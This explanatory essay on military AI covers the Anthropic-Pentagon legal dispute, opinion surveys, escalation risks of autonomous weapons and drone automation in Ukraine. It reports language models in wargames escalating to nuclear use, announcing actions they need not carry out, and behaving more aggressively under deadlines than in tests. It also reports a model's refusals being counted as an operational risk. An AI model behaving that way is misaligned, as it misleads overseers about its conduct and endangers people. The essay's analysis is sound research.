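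The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it would not accept a supplier's right to forbid them. In January the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

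Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Government lawyers later retreated from the contractor ban, which has no legal effect, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains. The formal designation followed on March 3.

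The government's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that it had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders made this demand at a meeting on December 4, when they told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

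No one rebutted Anthropic's evidence that, once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two exceptions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic would have had no direct way of knowing if the Pentagon ignored them.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so there were two cases. In the San Francisco case, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. Her order, Lin (2026), left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, but the judge found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She found that this violated the First Amendment and that the government had also denied the company a fair hearing beforehand.

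She based much of this on the government's conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the government's position.

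The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act requires only a reasonable judgment that the product poses a risk. The court did not dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought that the Act requires malice too.

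The appeals court's majority counted refusals as part of the risk. Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that people would die if a model started refusing requests during an operation. The California court described what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court also found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate a model already in service.

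On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

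The exclusion stands for now. On November 20, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his explanation that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

### A limit on machines or a limit on command?

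The dispute can be read as a supplier trying to keep a machine from killing without a person's decision. On this reading, Anthropic was in roughly the position a reluctant officer used to hold, because the government needed its cooperation and Anthropic refused it for two purposes. But a supplier is easier to replace than an officer corps. By May 1, Harris and Cho report, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems. Anthropic's executives are also unelected, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the leaders of AI companies among the people they worry about.

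The government believes a company tried to take part of its command. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argues that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

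Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, give a more general version that doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. A supplier can narrow a state's choices through its terms of use or by updating the model, and it has bargaining power simply because it could withdraw service. If only the supplier understands why a model refused a request, the state cannot check the reason. Over time, officers may stop asking for things the model won't do. Wei and Shu want states to own the software layer that routes tasks, applies the rules and records decisions, so that a state can replace one company's model with another's. They offer no data, but the design is sensible.

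Wei and Shu also insist that an authorised person must approve any use of lethal force, and that a model's output must never trigger it directly. This may surprise anyone who takes the government's side, because it is close to the limit Anthropic wanted on weapons, except that the state would impose it on itself.

The government had a good argument about who should decide, since no commander would want to call a company for permission during a battle. But its argument about sabotage was poor. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

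The dispute is decent evidence that a government will resist limits on its command. The Pentagon was prepared to lose a product it admired rather than accept two restrictions that it said would not affect its plans. It would presumably object at least as strongly to a machine that overruled it. But the Pentagon was defending its freedom to delegate to machines as it saw fit, so the same desire for command can lead to more autonomy in weapons.

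The dispute is weaker evidence of whether a government would accept the losses from a shutdown. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Officials may never have believed the models were dangerous, which is roughly what the California court concluded. If they did believe it, they continued in wartime to use a product they considered a threat.

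*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes models that refuse unlawful orders, but such a model might sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the D.C. Circuit accepted unexpected refusals as grounds for excluding a model. A government could address this by writing and testing the refusal rules itself, but then the check would depend on the people it was supposed to restrain.

### What officers and the public think

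Soldiers who depend on a weapon can be choosier than the people who buy it. For *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed several hundred US troops whose job is to call in air strikes. The troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly soldiers were close to the enemy. Human pilots flew those drones remotely, so the study shows unease about distance more than about machines making decisions.

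Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, asked more directly about AI by describing hypothetical systems to officers at the Army and Naval war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Their trust depended on how well the system worked, what it was for and who oversaw it, and their support for adopting a system did not always match their trust in it. These results and his study of cadets, who preferred teams in which humans direct the robots, suggest that officers would accept a good deal of autonomy under supervision. But all the respondents were American, and the questions were about weapons that someone still commanded.

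The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from a survey that Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) commissioned for *Beyond Killer Robots*. The January 2026 survey covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

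That last system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) A system that attacked rather than defended would probably have been rated lower.

Belief in AI's benefits predicted support better than anything else. Each extra point on the scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Moral objection to lethal machines had almost no association with the overall score, though it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, by 0.10 points per point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people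 expect rivals to build military AI anyway. If so, fear of AI would not reliably produce pressure to hold back.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the survey, so it gives little reason to expect China's public to be far more permissive than Germany's. The survey did not cover Russia, Ukraine or Israel.

These opinions only loosely constrain governments. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he told them that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. A government at war could make both arguments. Voters seldom choose a party based on its weapons procurement, and Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after Trump's order against Anthropic, but the government kept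 up its case.

Officers have more direct influence, since they help write the requirements, run the trials and decide during an operation whether to switch a weapon to automatic. But the Pentagon flew drones in large numbers even though troops preferred crewed aircraft. A ruler who buys machines because he distrusts his officers is unlikely to give them much say over the purchase.

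## Does handing decisions to machines make a war harder to limit or stop?

A president and his generals may disagree over who commands the weapons, but neither gains from a war that nobody meant to start. If automation makes such wars more likely, every government has another reason to keep command. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that it does. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, feed an arms race, and make crises less stable and escalation more likely. They had no war between autonomous forces to study, so they reasoned from the Cold War and from remotely controlled drones. Most of the later evidence comes from surveys and games, and some of it suggests that automation could have a calming effect.

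### Two machines reacting to each other

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about fruit flies on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two booksellers were using software that set their prices from each other's, one at 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other at 1.2706 times. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent (0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268), and the price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Neither rule was absurd by itself, and one seller was always undercutting the other.

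Automated forces could get into a similar loop. Suppose two such forces each answer an attack with a fixed multiple of the fire they have just received. If the multiples are *a* and *b*, every full exchange multiplies the fire by *ab*. To use invented numbers, if both multiples are 1.2, the product is 1.44 and ten exchanges increase the fire about 38-fold. If both are 0.8, ten exchanges reduce it to about 1 per cent of its starting level. If one side uses a restrained 0.9 and the other 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the fire still grows. The engineers on each side know only their own multiple, so they can't tell in advance whether the fire will grow or die down.

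Speed removes the chance to interrupt an exchange of fire, though it doesn't make the fire grow. If each force takes two seconds to respond, ten full exchanges last 40 seconds, which is less time than it takes to get a minister on the phone. The booksellers' software changed prices only about once a day, so there was plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually illustrate the danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, a fund company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) puts the losses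 at around a trillion dollars within minutes. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the fall by placing large orders that he never meant to fill. An enemy could similarly use decoys against automated weapons.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses the 2010 stock market "flash crash" in *Army of None* (2018) to explain what he calls a "flash war". The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee how two adversaries' systems would interact. This slightly overstates the problem, since each side can at least rehearse against a guess at the other's software. But fund managers could also have tested their software against guesses about their competitors', and the crash still surprised everyone.

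The analogy understates the danger in some ways. The crash ended after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a war, no equivalent authority can pause both sides, and a missile strike can't be reversed.

In other ways the analogy overstates the danger. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times while a drone is crossing a river, and drones run out of ammunition. An exchange of fire at machine speed would probably be intense, local and short. Leaders would then have to decide whether to send more forces, unless they had automated that decision too.

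The worse danger may be what leaders do before a war because they expect it to be fast. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that a government afraid of losing a conventional war within hours might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack. It might also delegate launch authority in advance. But he acknowledges that nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, and that software that detects a missile launch sooner gives a leader more time to think.

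### Signals that machines miss or cannot send

A fighter pilot can warn off an intruding aircraft by flying alongside it or firing across its nose, but the warning works only if the other pilot understands it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes an AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. The example is hypothetical but plausible. A warning shot and a badly aimed one look much the same to a sensor, and soldiers tell them apart from context, such as whether the other side had been shouting at them beforehand.

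Signaling intentions through a machine is also difficult. When a drone holds its fire, the other side can't tell whether somebody ordered restraint, the sensors missed the target or the gun jammed. Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot observe how autonomous a system is, and that a state will struggle to convince an enemy that a software failure was an accident. A government that quietly switches its patrol boats from automatic to manual control has made a real concession, but its rival can't see the change.

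The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot can hold fire until it is sure of its target, because it has no life to protect. Frightened sentries often shoot before they are sure. Engineers could require a ground robot to take two separate hits before it returned fire, a stricter rule than most armies would impose on their soldiers. But the army would have to accept losing some robots, and an enemy who learned of the rule would know he could hit a robot once without drawing return fire from it.

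### Fear of being struck first

In a stable crisis, neither side gains much by attacking first. The crisis becomes unstable if each side fears that its weapons won't survive the other's first strike. Horowitz examines whether AI could find the weapons that states rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, chiefly mobile missile launchers and submarines, and so create this fear. Drones could watch the roads, sensors could listen in narrow sea passages, and software could combine the results almost at once.

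He doubts that this will work soon. An attacker who finds a launcher must still pass on its position and hit it before it moves, and must do the same to every other launcher at the same moment. At sea, small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long.

However, James Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article for a US Air Force journal, that AI's effect on stability will depend as much on what states think it can do as on what it can actually do. A government that boasts about its submarine-hunting drones may frighten a rival into a more dangerous posture even if the drones have never found a submarine.

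For a 2023 study, which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer recruited military officers, officials and academics from around the world to play wargames about a nuclear crisis. Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had the hack launched a nuclear attack. The games concerned hacking rather than autonomous weapons, but a state that automated more of its command system would give an enemy more software to attack.

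### One mistake across a whole fleet

People make mistakes more or less independently, but copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an army posts 1,000 sentries along a border, each with a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly firing a shot on a given night. If their errors are independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance of a false shot that night, and if there is one, it will almost certainly be the only one. If the army instead uses 1,000 copies of one program, and a rare weather pattern fools all of them on one night in 10,000, the average is still 0.1 false shots per night, but all 1,000 copies fire on the same night.

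Many accidental shots at once are much more dangerous than a single one, because a neighbouring state may accept that one shot was an accident, but a thousand at the same moment look as if someone ordered them.

Copies of a program are especially likely to fail together in conditions engineers haven't tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe, which could perform badly in the tropics. An enemy who discovered such a flaw could trigger it in every unit at once.

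Shared software is also easier to correct, because engineers can fix a flaw in every copy overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its sentries one by one. An army could also run different models in different sectors so that one error did not affect the whole border, though this would be more expensive and less convenient. Horowitz expects the risk to be greatest early on, when users trust a new technology more than it deserves. After some accidents they tend to trust it too little, and their trust matches its performance only with experience. Excessive early trust therefore matters most for shared software, because the first serious error may also be the largest.

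### When nobody is in the cockpit

The best evidence against Altmann and Sauer comes from wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg, an American political scientist, ran with national security professionals for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Different groups played through the same crisis, but in some versions the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft and in others a drone. Groups that had lost a drone retaliated with less force.

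In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if two pilots had died.

Uncrewed weapons may also lead to more incidents, even if each one is less serious, because a government will send a drone where it would not send a pilot, and the enemy will be readier to shoot at it. Lin-Greenberg's drones were also remotely controlled by a crew, and in his games, as in the White House, people decided how to respond and could treat a lost machine as less important than a lost crew. An automated force would do the same only if its programmers had provided for it. His results are therefore a good argument for uncrewed weapons, but only a weak one for automating the decision to retaliate.

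### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Automation could also help a state win a confrontation without fighting. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, and Schelling's trip-wire was one answer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a modern version in three survey experiments in Britain.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In a later version he threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

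In the first experiment, 800 members of the public thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely, when the threat was automated than when Putin kept the decision. One in five strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with about one in nine when he kept the decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would have the last word. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

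The third group was 117 members of the British parliament. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at essentially the same level whether Putin decided (38.5 per cent) or the AI did (39.1 per cent). But they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

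These effects are fairly small, even in a favourable setting. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real government would find that hard to prove. They also were not asked whether a leader would want such a system, given that he would have to bet his country on sensors that could mistake a training flight for an attack.

Like the trip-wire, such a threat works only if the target can stay safe by not crossing the line. An AI with its own military objectives might attack anyway, so it would be of little use for this kind of threat. Leaders who want automated threats therefore have a reason to give up the decision to fire, but they also have a strong reason to set the conditions for firing themselves.

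### What human players did with autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation that works for the Pentagon, tried to combine these arguments in a game. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues had human players act out a scenario in which the United States and its allies confronted China in East Asia and both sides relied heavily on autonomous systems.

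The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, particularly signals of de-escalation. They thought the mix of people and machines on each side, and their roles, would affect how a crisis developed.

A game like this can usefully illustrate how a crisis might go wrong. It is weak evidence of how often crises would go wrong, because the organisers have to decide how weapons that do not yet exist will behave. If they expect machines to react quickly and misread signals, the machines in the game will do so.

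### Language models in command

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put a single model in charge of eight fictional countries and repeated the exercise with five models. All five escalated at times, in ways the researchers found hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they used are several generations old.

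Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

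Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. Opponents de-escalated after nuclear action in only a quarter of the 268 cases that Payne could follow up.

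GPT-5.2 played more aggressively in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly by holding back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest moves rose from 175 on Payne's scale (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot completely separate the two effects.

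He also gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent saw only the result. In one game GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. All-out war happened three times in the tournament, and only Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately.

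How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on which models were playing. These are three games from the same scenario, a test of a state's commitment to its allies:

| Players | Highest point reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 (threat of strategic nuclear attack) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 (past the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, at 450) | 19 turns |
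| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |

This resembles the two forces on the river, where the outcome depends on both sides' rules. A defence ministry that tested its model only against a copy of that model could be much too confident in the results.

The game's rules make the headline numbers less alarming. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but players faced no civilian deaths and answered to no parliament. A player trying to win therefore had little reason to make concessions. The briefings also discouraged them; in one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming", but he did not run the same game with human players,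 so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the models rather than the scoring.

None of this reveals much about weapons already in use. The software in an interceptor drone recognises shapes and steers. It doesn't assess an enemy's resolve or choose between a blockade and a nuclear strike. Payne himself says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The games are more relevant to decision-support systems, some of which already use language models. An officer with a strong automation bias might approve the advice of a model that treats tactical nuclear weapons as one more option. GPT-5.2's behaviour also suggests that a model can seem restrained in tests and then give very different advice when time is short, as it usually is in war. So a ministry should at least test its models under deadlines and against unfamiliar opponents. *The Nuclear Decision-Making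 Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of work to nuclear proliferation and arms control. But the 95 per cent rate of nuclear use in Payne's game applies only to that game.

### Is this a private reason to keep control, or a shared one?

A state that lets machines make military decisions bears some of the risk itself, because if they start a war with a nuclear power, it will suffer, as its neighbours may too. Horowitz thinks that armed forces want full control of their weapons for this kind of reason, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. Altmann and Sauer also defend meaningful human control on strategic grounds, as well as legal and ethical ones.

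The two forces on the river show why a state benefits from being able to stop its own machines even if the enemy can't do the same. If each side only returns fire, a ceasefire order that works on one side ends the whole exchange, because the other side's machines soon have no fire to return. This requires no treaty, and it fails only if the enemy's machines keep attacking when no one is firing at them, as an AI with its own military objectives might.

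Each state would rather the other slowed its weapons down or programmed them to respond more mildly. If both sides return 1.2 times the fire they receive, one state could stop the fire from growing by cutting its own multiple to 0.8, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. But it would then return less fire than it received while its enemy returned more, so it would bear the whole burden of restraint and share the benefit with its enemy. This is why Horowitz looks to agreements for help. One of his suggestions is an accord on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies used to keep encounters at sea from escalating.

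Self-interest makes some states more cautious about military AI than others. Horowitz expects governments that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer chances with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may prefer a machine that might fire by mistake to one that might never fire. He mentions North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that could be tempted to automate. Other states may want some of the risk because it frightens the people they are trying to coerce.

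The danger of escalation gives most governments a sound selfish reason to keep nuclear launch in human hands and to pay for a way to recall their autonomous weapons. It gives them much less reason to slow those weapons down, because a state that does so alone may lose the first battle, and its enemy will benefit from the extra safety.

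## What pushes states to let machines decide more?

For most governments, losing the first battle of a war is a distant worry. Ukraine and Russia, which have fought each other with drones since 2022, have a more ordinary reason to automate, which is that pilots often lose contact with their drones before the drones reach the target.

### When the radio link fails

The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise on the same frequency. The link is usually worst in the last seconds of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers that protect the target.

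Terminal guidance is the most common remedy. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. Because a person chose the target, the Pentagon's directive would class such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

Autonomous navigation seems to make attack drones much more likely to hit their targets. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2025 study of Ukraine's military AI that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. By her figures, one hit takes five to ten drones without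 the software and one or two with it.

These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and they don't quite agree, since Watling and Reynolds imply that 20 to 40 per cent of drones got through without help. But even if the true figure was 40 per cent, a rise to 70 per cent would give an army 75 per cent more hits from the same number of drones.

Armies can counter jamming without letting software choose targets, though. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them. Jammers can't affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Outlook India also points out that a drone can navigate without a link and still need an operator to select and approve its target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike,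 armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen.

If the pilot will have no picture by the end of the flight, he can't mark a target on a screen, so the army must either send the drone to fixed coordinates or let software look for a target. Russia's V2U attack drone appears to use software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysts who took apart captured V2Us and found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, V2Us have picked their own targets and flown in groups, apparently recognising one another by painted markings. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody was steering, but weak evidence of how well the software chooses targets.

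### Attacks too fast for people

A missile that crosses a warship's horizon 25 kilometres away at 900 metres a second will arrive in about 28 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot can deal with only two missiles in that time, so an attack by eight will get through. Navies accepted automatic guns like Phalanx decades ago for this reason, and few people now object to them.

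Fewer attacks are this fast than advocates of autonomy sometimes imply. A propeller-driven Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or 3 kilometres a minute. That leaves time for a person to decide, as the operators of Ukraine's newer interceptors still do.

Speed also matters in planning. The Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone video that analysts had no time to watch. In a 2026 paper addressed to Congress, ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites press reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran to help produce targets faster than a purely human staff could have. ARI adds that there were targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the system's recommendations.

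Those analysts' commanders wanted speed because the side that observes and decides faster can strike before the other reacts. The analysts were not trying to stop a missile 28 seconds away, so a government could give up some of this speed without losing a ship. It would still lose an advantage, and its generals would warn it about that.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Defences that can't wait that long would be exempt, and operational commanders could obtain waivers. The exemption is sensible, but the waivers are more of a problem because commanders would most want them in the fights where five seconds mattered. The rule also doesn't help when a drone has lost its link to its operator, because the operator can't communicate a decision to it.

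### More drones than pilots, and too few soldiers

Drones are cheap and quick to build, but their pilots take time to train, and the enemy hunts those pilots. Firstpost, an Indian news site, notes that each drone has traditionally needed its own operator, which stretched Ukraine's manpower. It describes Ukrainian strikes in which people gave the drones a target zone and the drones determined when and how to attack.

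Human supervision weakens as each operator is given more drones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each drone needs a decision every two minutes and a person takes 20 seconds to make one. One person can then supervise at most six drones (120 ÷ 20). If the army gives him 30, either most of them must wait or act without him, or he must approve each proposal in four seconds. An army that buys 30 drones per operator has in effect accepted one of these outcomes, whatever its doctrine on human control.

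Ukraine has less choice than most states. In April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25, an unpopular measure that President Zelensky had put off for months, but its brigades have remained short of infantry. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure explains why a country short of soldiers wants more drones, but because people flew most of those drones, it isn't evidence that drones do better when software picks the target.

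Richer countries also worry about being outnumbered. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, argues that the United States needs better sensors, AI and autonomy to offset the larger forces of China and other rivals. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, reports that the think tank also wanted a new command and a corps of specialists to run these systems.

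### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Most of these constraints would not have applied to the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because it had no link to jam and needed no pilot.

Meduza lists the evidence that the drone chose its own target after people had sent it to the gas station. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones carried unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which Ukrainian experts were able to read. The experts found terrain images, which would have helped the drone stay on course, and code that they say showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

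The drone's target was probably the gas station's propane tanks, but it never reached them. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths therefore came from a flying error rather than the choice of target, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall. People had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. The case is good evidence that Russia is using this kind of weapon, but weaker evidence on whether the software chooses worse than a person would.

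All the technical findings come from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees the strike. New York Times reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The module shows only that the drone could have chosen a target. The code is stronger evidence, but the published accounts don't mention anyone outside Ukraine who has checked it.

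Bondar told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested its own autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that its quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

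Zaporizhzhia has since put up about 240 miles of netting. Residents have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If the sheets work, Russian engineers will have to retrain the software, so people will still be making decisions about these drones, but they will make them days or weeks before the attack.

### Fear of a rival's lead

A state that faces none of these pressures today may still automate because it expects a rival to. That expectation is reasonable because it would be difficult to keep the technology from anyone. American export controls cover the large chips in data centres but not the small Jetson Orin modules, which start at $249.

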